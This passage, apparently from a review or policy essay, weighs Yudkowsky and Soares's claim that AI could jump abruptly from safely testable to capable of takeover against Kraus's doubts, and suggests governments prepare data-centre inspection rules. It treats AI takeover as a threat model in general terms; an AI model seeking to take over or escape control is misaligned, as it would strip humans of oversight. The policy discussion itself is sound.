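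How serious the objection is depends on whether AI becomes dangerous gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to take over. If they are right, tests before the break may give no useful warning, and only an early ban would work. Kraus finds that they don't clearly explain why they expect such a break. Without better reasons to expect one, precaution supports preparing restrictions more than imposing them now. Governments could start by agreeing who would inspect the data centres, what the inspectors would look for, and which results would oblige everyone to stop.
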